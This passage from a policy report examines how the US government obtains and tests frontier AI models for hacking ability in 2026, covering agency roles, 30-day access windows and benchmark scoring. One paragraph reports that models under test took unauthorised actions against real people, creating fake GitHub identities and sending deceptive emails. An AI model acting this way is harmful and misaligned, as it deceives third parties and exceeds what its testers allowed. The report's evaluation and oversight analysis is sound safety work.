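A second document from June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. It gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to write standard methods for testing such systems. Kratsios and Cairncross review the methods before any publication. The Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director must also write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, in coordination with Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury.

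These tests measure different things from the order's benchmark. An intelligence agency that wants to run a model on a secret network needs to know whether the model is reliable, whether its operators can control it and whether an enemy could tamper with it. A model could do well on all of this and still be very good at hacking hospitals. But the same NSA specialists may well work on both kinds of test, and methods developed for one can be used for the other.

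The memorandum does not mention Commerce or give it a task, and the commerce secretary is not among the fifteen officials to whom Trump addressed it. The table lists the roles that the two documents assign by name.

| Body | Benchmark and threshold (order) | Determination (order) | Test methods for national security AI (NSPM-11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint developer | Decides | Joint author |
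| Treasury | Joint developer | None | None |
| CISA | Joint developer | Adviser | None |
| ONCD | Adviser | Adviser | Reviewer |
| OSTP's director | Adviser | Adviser | Reviewer |
| Commerce, through NIST | Adviser | None | None |
| Director of National Intelligence | None | None | Joint author |

According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026), a third document, a memorandum of 12 June, also strengthened the NSA by expanding its authority over the security of the government's most sensitive networks, and replaced directives from 1990 and 2022. The memorandum gives the NSA no additional say over what a company releases to the public, because it concerns those networks.

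### The rivalry of spring 2026

Commerce's small role followed an open fight inside the administration between the department and national security aides. The Washington Post's sources called it a "knife fight". *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) draws on reports in the Post and Politico to describe the dispute. In early May, the administration was considering a government vetting process for new models. Within days it was distancing itself from tighter regulation, and a lobbyist complained to Politico that White House factions disagreed about what should happen.

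Cairncross proposed a new evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The centre would have competed directly with CAISI. But around the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI. The two plans may have been rival solutions to the same problem, which was that CAISI had the testers but the White House did not control it.

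CAISI has had at least one public setback. It announced on its website new voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, then took the page down. The Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. There is no sign that the agreements ended, but a developer deciding which agency to deal with would have noticed the removal.

The signed order settled the matter mostly in favour of the national security side but did not create the new centre. The allocation of roles was probably fixed by late May. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

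The best-documented change between drafts was to the period of pre-release access requested, which fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the final order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It is unclear whether the 90-day version came before the leaked draft or the number was one of the few late edits. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected the longer period out of concern for innovation, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition once it was shortened. If so, Sacks did the most to reshape the order in its last weeks, although he held none of the offices it names.

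### The case for the NSA and the case for CAISI

The argument about where testing belongs continued after the signing. Both sides tend to confuse measuring what a model can do with deciding whether the result is serious.

The NSA has a strong claim to the second job, because its staff know what works in real operations and what foreign hackers can already do. They can also test a model against copies of military systems whose weaknesses are secret. A civilian agency could borrow some of these experts, as CAISI does through its interagency taskforce, but the NSA would decide what to share.

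OpenAI is the main public advocate of placing the evaluation work under a civilian agency. Horizon reports that the company and others in the industry favor this arrangement and have pressed the government to preserve CAISI's role and make it more central. There are several reasons to agree with them, some better than others.

One argument for having CAISI test the models is that developers trust it. They have been giving it unreleased models under voluntary agreements, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and a voluntary framework gets fewer models if companies dislike the agency doing the testing. But companies also have an interest in a tester that cannot compel them to do anything. Their preference for CAISI is therefore good evidence that they will cooperate with it, but weaker evidence that it would test them hardest.

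Another reason is that the NSA has its own use for hacking tools. A model that writes excellent exploits is a threat to American networks and also a potential asset for an agency that attacks foreign ones. If the model finds an unknown flaw during a test, a defender would want to tell the software's maker at once, while an intelligence officer might want to keep the flaw secret and use it. NSPM-11 also directs the military and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", so the NSA's director has to judge how dangerous a model is while under instructions to help adopt it. This doesn't prove that the agency would distort a result, but it gives outsiders reason to want a second opinion. The order doesn't guarantee one from any agency without a national security mission or a place in the White House.

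CAISI also has the advantage of being more open, at least in principle. It can publish its methods so that other researchers can find mistakes in them, whereas the order classifies the benchmark from the start. In practice, this advantage has shrunk. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News.

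Uren points out that developers also worry about models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, which are outside the NSA's field. He concludes that intelligence agencies should take part in assessments without being in charge of them. CAISI already covers these subjects. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports, for instance, that in October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Moving cyber assessments to the NSA would leave two agencies testing the same models and sending separate requests to the developer. That would be inconvenient but not a serious problem, and specialised tests may well need specialists to run them.

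On balance, CAISI seems better suited to producing evaluation results and the NSA to interpreting them. The two agencies already work together on evaluations, and CAISI leads the unclassified ones, so the arrangement may work better in practice than the order's wording suggests. But the order doesn't ensure that the NSA's director will see CAISI's findings before signing a determination. Requiring the director to consult Commerce as well would fix this without a new agency or more money.

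### The objection to Treasury's role

The Brennan Center raises a different concern, that Treasury, the first agency on the order's list, lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI. In its view, the order turns to Treasury to fill a gap left at CISA and the NSA. The administration has forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, on top of the agency's other staff losses, and last year it removed NSA leaders in what the Center calls a politically motivated purge.

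Treasury is a useful partner because it regulates many banks, which are among the most likely targets of a capable attacker and have the money and staff to act quickly on a warning. Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Horizon counts him among the most active officials on AI since then. But his involvement is not a substitute for a staff that can test models.

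Part of the objection also overstates Treasury's power over the benchmark. Treasury shares that work equally with the NSA and CISA, and it has no guaranteed say when the NSA's director then makes a determination. If Treasury's inexperience weakens the benchmark, it will most likely be through the choice of threshold, or because the NSA ends up doing most of the technical work and the other two agencies cannot check it. The Center's concern about expertise applies fully to the clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, because the order puts Treasury in charge of it and gives the NSA and CISA only a consultative role.

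### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to Trump and Wiles. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, lists among the members Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, and says Ferguson leads the group with Clayton.

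Neither list includes Cairncross, Kratsios, Lutnick or the NSA's director. The lists may be incomplete, but these four run or directly oversee the offices that know most about the existing process. Clayton's appointment is also a shift, because the order gives the Director of National Intelligence no named role in the benchmark or determination, although in May Cairncross had wanted to put a testing centre under that office.

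The Force's first task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is the beginning of February 2027. The report could recommend giving the determination to another official, or moving CAISI. Until Trump acts on such a recommendation, the NSA's director keeps the determination under the order. By 8 November, the White House was describing the Force as formally established.

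At the end of September, AI executives met Trump at the White House and, by his account, signed a voluntary accord that amounts to self-policing. ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. If nobody monitors the accord, the NSA's determination will remain one of the few cases in which an official outside the companies assesses a model before release.

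CAISI's position has become less clear since its officials were asked to report informally to the White House. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Although CAISI is excluded from the determination, it still works with the NSA and CISA, as their joint guidance of October shows.

The voluntary framework might specify which agency a developer should approach and which one will test the model. The White House completed it in August, but as of 10 September it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public documents may therefore be out of date on these agency roles, and a reporter could learn more by asking a company which office received its model than by reading the order.

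### What Congress could fix in law

All of these roles rest on presidential documents and departmental decisions. Trump could move the determination from the NSA to Clayton by signing a new document, and the commerce secretary, who turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, could presumably change it again. The system can therefore adapt quickly, but evaluators have little protection if they reach a conclusion that the White House dislikes.

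The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and a clear leadership structure. It notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them, a step that Section 3(c) avoids. Such an authority would be the option best protected from political pressure, but it would also take the longest to build. A more modest law could establish CAISI by name, set out its duties, and require the NSA's director to consult it.

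The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that goes further, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in a testing programme at a different agency, the Energy Department. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

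## How the government gets a model to test

No US law requires a developer to hand over a model for testing before release. Federal testers get models through two voluntary routes: CAISI's agreements with individual companies, and a wider framework that Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 called for and the White House completed in August 2026. Six companies also signed an accord at the White House in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a plan built on independent audits and internal controls. It doesn't give federal testers another way to get models. The companies will hire the auditors themselves by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

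### CAISI's agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on a web page it later took down.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so some of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations probably used versions with safeguards intact. The agreements also support tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. An NSA specialist could therefore help test a model that a developer supplied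 to CAISI.

The announcement gives no minimum number of days or amount of computing power, and it mentions only voluntary improvements to products. If CAISI finds that a model writes dangerous exploits, the developer can still release the model.

Meta was not among the five companies. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

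### Section 3(b) and the 30-day window

Under Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The terms of access must protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against leaks and disloyal insiders. They also restrict what testers may tell outsiders. The developer and the government can together choose which "trusted partners" get the model early.

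Under the White House text, the 30 days end on the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than public release. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public, the window would have closed when the first Glasswing partners received the model. Some news outlets, such as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), instead describe the 30 days as the last month before public release.

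The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offers the government one week is still within the order's terms. The May draft set a minimum of 90 days, Axios reported, while companies wanted only 14, according to CGTN.

The 30 days of access apply to covered models, but the government can hardly determine whether a model is covered without testing it first. The order doesn't specify whether that first test counts toward the 30 days or on what terms the developer supplies the model for it. An assessor should ask when the government made this determination, because making it within the 30 days would leave less than a full month for the rest of the testing.

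Some of the framework's contents leaked after the White House went through it with companies on 4 August. According to Axios, it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and record in detail who uses them. A mix of administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

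During the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. Under that reading, the restriction would stop a company from using a dangerous model internally while the government examined it. It would also give the company a strong reason to keep the window short, since developers use their newest models in their own work.

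The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never suited to Chinese models. Excluding American open-weight models is still odd, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad test result, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. CAISI can test open-weight models without permission after their release, as it did with DeepSeek's, but attackers can download them by then too.

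### Choosing the trusted partners

Giving chosen partners early access to a model gives defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing was meant to do, but it also gives those partners a commercial advantage over competitors who have to wait. In August it was unclear who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

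The government has already influenced such choices without the framework. When about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports that one reason was that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic later expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of work with the government and others.

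OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6, which it first released under restrictions on 26 June. According to teiss, the company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Section 3(b) makes the choice of customers a joint decision but provides no way to settle a disagreement.

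### How the terms of access change a result

Two agencies can test nominally the same model and get very different results. To interpret a score, an outsider needs to know which version the testers had, whether its safeguards were on, how much computing power they could use, how long they had, and where the model ran.

In August, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Results from a near-final version apply to the model people will use. An early version gives testers more time, but further training may make the model better at hacking after they have finished. The best arrangement would probably be to prepare the tests on an early version and take the final scores from a near-final one.

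Anthropic's June models show why it matters whether an agency tests a model with or without its safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model in two configurations, so they share a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. An agency that tested only Fable 5 might record almost no exploits and learn little about what the model could do for someone with a jailbreak. Testing only Mythos 5 would reveal that capability, but not how well the public version resists misuse.

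Computing power matters because a model may fail at a task many times before it succeeds. Suppose a model takes over a simulated server in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Testers who can afford only ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 100 attempts, the chance is 87%. A poorly funded test may therefore miss a skill that an attacker with more money could use. Performance also varies with the amount of "thinking" in each attempt, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows.

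The testers may also need the developer's testing software. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. A government team that gets the model without these tools may report a lower score than the developer and not know whether the model or its own set-up caused the difference.

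The last choice is whether to run the model on the company's computers or the government's. If testers use the company's service, they need no special hardware, but the company may be able to see their questions. That would be a serious problem for a classified benchmark, because the company could learn its contents or even train a later model on them. Running a copy on government machines keeps the questions secret and lets officials control the logs. But the government then needs enough chips to run the model, and the developer has to trust the government to protect weights that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

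Wherever the model runs, the testers also have to contain it. Britain's AISI gave models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards for tests in July. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI traced these actions to a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring, which take time to set up and check.

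### What fits into 30 days

No agency has published a schedule for the 30 days. The calendar below is illustrative and applies to a team that already has cleared staff, a working test environment and both versions of the model. The 30 days include only about 21 working days, although automated tests can run through the weekends.

| Days | Work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Install the model, confirm the version, connect its tools and check that it cannot reach the internet | The model escapes, or the team has the wrong version |
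| 5–7 | Trial runs on tasks that earlier models have done | A faulty set-up makes the model look weak |
| 8–16 | Capability tests without safeguards, with many attempts at each task | Too few attempts to reveal a rare success |
| 14–19 | Specialists read the records and repeat doubtful runs | The model fooled the automatic scorer |
| 17–22 | Tests of the public version, including a search for jailbreaks | The team mistakes a short search for proof that none exists |
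| 23–25 | Write-up, consultation and the NSA director's determination | Officials have no time to question the testers |
| 26–30 | The developer repairs safeguards, and the testers check the repairs | A repair arrives too late to test |

A government team can fit one careful round of capability tests into the six days available, but a search for jailbreaks is much harder to fit. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests. To match that in six days, the team would need almost 4,900 such chips running day and night. It would do better to examine OpenAI's results and try attacks that the company had not tried.

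The schedule leaves no time for a second full round of testing. If the developer delivers an improved model on day 15, the testers must either start again or report on a version that nobody will release. Set-up and trial runs would have taken half of the 14 days that companies had asked for. The 90 days in the May draft would have allowed a second round and some work on questions that take longer to answer, such as whether utilities could patch the flaws a model found.

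Models also arrive close together. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, OpenAI began its restricted release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. With a full 30-day window before each date, consecutive windows would have overlapped. CAISI's Cyber team is small, so each model may get much less than a month of the team's attention during its window.

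### How agencies lost or lacked access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic had briefed CISA but had not given it access to Mythos Preview, Axios reported. The NSA was using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed its efforts to get access.

A briefing is a poor substitute for access to the model. CISA's staff could repeat what Anthropic had told them, but they could not run the model on a water plant's control software to see what it found. Other agencies might have run such tests for them, but CISA knows best which civilian systems to test.

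The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was another obstacle. In February, after the contract dispute over military uses of Claude, the Defense Department moved to stop doing business with Anthropic and to make its own suppliers do the same. In April, the White House was negotiating wider federal use of Mythos Preview while the Defense Department's effort continued, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

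The designation did not keep the model from the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Axios found that the NSA was one of the organisations Anthropic had not named as having access, and that other parts of the department were also using the model. The NSA later obtained exceptions for its work with the company. The designation therefore seems to have made access slower and legally awkward without preventing it, at least for an agency with enough influence to get an exception.

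In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of a separate dispute, over the export controls the administration had imposed on Anthropic that month. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, also lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. The NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

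The administration later lifted the restrictions, but until then a decision by one part of the government had taken a model away from the NSA, whose director determines which models are covered. A signed agreement with a developer would not have prevented this, though a copy on the NSA's own machines might have, depending on the terms.

### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference that the agency wants "access to all the models." He did not name the companies in talks with the agency or disclose whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy in a government environment or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks.

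Only some of this access would help the government assess a model. An analyst who summarises documents with a released model is using it with its safeguards on, after the public already has it. Kosiba's remarks also did not show that the framework was fully operating or that any company had supplied a model through it.

Most public evidence of who takes part comes from announcements and reports of meetings. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) lists several companies at the August meeting and describes the government's earlier work with OpenAI and Google. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

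| Developer | Announced agreement with CAISI | Publicly known early access | At the August meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024, renegotiated | Mythos Preview | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2024, renegotiated | GPT-5.6 | Yes |
| Google | May 2026 | 3.5 Flash Cyber | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not public | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not public | Not reported |
| Meta | None by May 2026 | Not public | Yes |
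| Nvidia | None by May 2026 | Not public | Yes |

All three known cases of early access came before the framework was complete. They show that the leading developers will cooperate, but they are not evidence that the framework works. After the June suspension, Anthropic said it would work more closely with the government on new pre-release testing.

### Whether developers have leverage over the testers

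A developer that can refuse a test can also negotiate its terms. It can limit testing to ten days, keep the safeguards on or cap the number of attempts, and the testers may accept because a poor test seems better than none. An agency that depends on the same few companies for its next model also has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also gave feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

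The government has strong leverage over the companies because it is a large customer and can restrict exports, as it did to Anthropic in June. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) similarly describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

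Some critics think this makes the system voluntary in name only. They warn that an "informal" licensing regime, with no published criteria or way to appeal, lets officials decide which companies reach the market (Roytburg, 2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

The reply is convincing about whether a large American developer will submit a model at all, but less so about the terms of testing. The Commerce Department is unlikely to impose export controls because a company supplied a model for two weeks when testers wanted four, or allowed ten attempts at a task when they wanted 100. CAISI's evaluators cannot make such threats, and they may never report these limits to the officials who can. The threats also work poorly on a company that sells little to the government.

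Using these powers can also hurt the government. The NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos 5 because of the June export controls. Written minimum terms of access for each test would be more useful to the evaluators than another threat. They could guarantee a version of the model without safeguards, a fixed number of days and enough computing power for repeated attempts.

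## How a model's hacking ability is measured

An agency's testers choose which tasks to give a model. The more closely a task resembles a real attack, the longer each attempt takes and the fewer attempts the testers can make. The government's benchmark is classified, but CAISI and Britain's AISI have published enough results to show how such tests work and how they go wrong.

### Question sets and capture-the-flag puzzles

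The simplest tests are sets of questions about computer security, often multiple choice. They take minutes to run and a computer can mark them, but a model that guesses every time gets about 25% if each question has four options. A high score shows that a model has learned the material, but not that it can carry out an attack, which also involves running tools, reading unexpected output and changing plans. AISI started with chat-based questioning and moved to harder tests as models improved.

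In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades these tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks, of which 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 apprentices, 19 practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight experts with more than ten. According to AISI, the best models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

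Solving a puzzle shows that a model has a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and can use it without help. But every puzzle has a solution that someone put there on purpose, while a real system may have no usable flaw. Expert-level scores can also depend on very few tasks. If a set has eight expert-level tasks, each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

### Finding flaws in real code

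Testers can give a model real software instead. If they already know where the flaws are, they can count how many the model misses. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software for weaknesses, did this with web applications. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Without the source code, GPT-5.5 also beat an earlier model that had it, so it was probably testing the running application and not just spotting suspicious code.

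A more realistic test has the model search current software for unreported flaws, known as zero-days. The security firm Irregular has such a test, called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes several zero-days, some in widely used software and mobile devices, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited but GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. For two weeks, AISI had several frontier models look for flaws in a staging copy of its own research platform. They found a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

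Finding a new flaw is strong evidence of skill because the model cannot have memorised the answer. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so testers can report a count but not a percentage. The count also depends on how they organise the search. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working separately found 21 flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents that shared information found 266. The agents that shared information used only about four times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), so the extra tokens alone probably don't explain the difference.

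Success at this is no guide to exploit-writing. XBOW judged Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them.

### Writing an exploit for a known flaw

CyberGym, one of the tests that stop at a proof of concept, has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects and mainly counts a crash as a pass. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduces a test with 16 milestones to show where models get stuck after the crash.

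The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the flawed software, a short description of the flaw and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. An automatic scorer then runs the model's code against untouched copies of the software. For the harder milestones, the scorer generates new random values for each check, and the exploit has to work three times in a row. The model therefore cannot pass by claiming success or by reusing a lucky result.

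The table gives the number of flaws on which four of the nine models reached each stage in the best of three runs.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's protective sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
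| Ran code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of a run | $204 | $51 | $28 | $30 |

If the test had stopped once the model triggered the flaw, GPT-5.5 would have scored almost three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview. But at the last stage, which matters most to an attacker, Mythos Preview scored 18 and GPT-5.5 scored 0. This result seems to conflict with XBOW's view that Mythos Preview is weaker at exploiting flaws. XBOW found that the model did much worse without access to the live site, so the difference may come from the kind of target. Assessors should be wary of general claims about "exploitation" based on a single type of software.

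A full pass on ExploitBench shows that a model can do much of the work of turning a published patch into an attack on people who haven't installed it, but not that the model could have found the flaw itself. The test also runs V8 alone, without the further defences of a complete browser.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all. Models start with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether they can break in.

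Because few models finish, the average number of steps completed is often more useful than the number of finished runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. However, a step count doesn't show why a model stopped. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

Failure on a range can be misleading too. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a second AISI range that simulates industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never properly attempted the industrial part, so its failure is little evidence that it couldn't attack a power station. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

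The most demanding published test is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The range had stronger defences, and its designers had not deliberately left a route open. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five-hour break-in described in many headlines was the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI tested the pre-release version in four days, so a team that can run several attempts at once should be able to test a model on a range within the 30 days that the executive order allows.

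Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It adds that a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a well-built network from the inside when nobody responds. It is weak evidence that they can get in from outside, and no evidence that they can avoid being noticed.

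### Error bars and repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks. Its score is 40%, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. A confidence interval estimates how different. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small tests. For a score p on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- distance to each end = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

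For a model that solved 20 of 50 tasks, the interval is centred on 40.7% and extends 13.1 percentage points either side, from about 28% to 54%. A second model that solved 25 of the 50 might be no better. If both models did the same tasks, the testers can compare them task by task, which may show whether the second is better.

Results on ranges have much wider confidence intervals because testers can do so few runs. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which gives an interval of 11% to 60%. The later version completed it in 6 of 10, which gives 31% to 83%. The later version is probably better, but these results alone don't prove it. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 completions in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

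Readers should also check what a chart's error bars show. In CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the bars on the chart of overall ability are 95% intervals, but those on the chart of cyber scores are standard errors. A standard-error bar is about half as long as a 95% interval, so the cyber scores look more certain than they would with 95% intervals. Neither kind of bar accounts for errors caused by a badly designed test.

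The number of attempts matters as much as the number of tasks. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰), so two accurate reports could score it at 5% and 64%. A score means little unless the testers disclose how many attempts the model had and whether they counted the average result or the best.

Evaluators score repeated attempts differently. AISI averages its results on short tasks over five attempts, while ExploitBench takes the best of three. Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a newer version of GLM-5.2, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks "at least once", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model could have completed those three attacks on nearly every attempt or only once each by luck.

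The best result from many attempts is a good measure of the risk from an attacker who can fail repeatedly without being caught, such as someone writing an exploit on their own computer. The average result more closely reflects the risk on a monitored network, where one failure may alert the defenders.

The 64% also holds only if the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. An average of 5% over 20 tasks could mean that the model has a small chance of solving each task. It could also mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 19, in which case further attempts wouldn't help. A table of results for each task would show which is true.

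### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI's published cyber results are mostly for Chinese models, with American ones for comparison.

| Date | Model | Test | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles | 40% | GPT-5: 74% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond, 285 hard puzzles | 32% | GPT-5.5: 71%; Opus 4.6: 46%; GPT-5.4 mini: 32% |
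| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 32% | Leading US models: 76%; GLM-5.2: 24% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 17 | Leading US models: 28.5; GLM-5.2: 11 |

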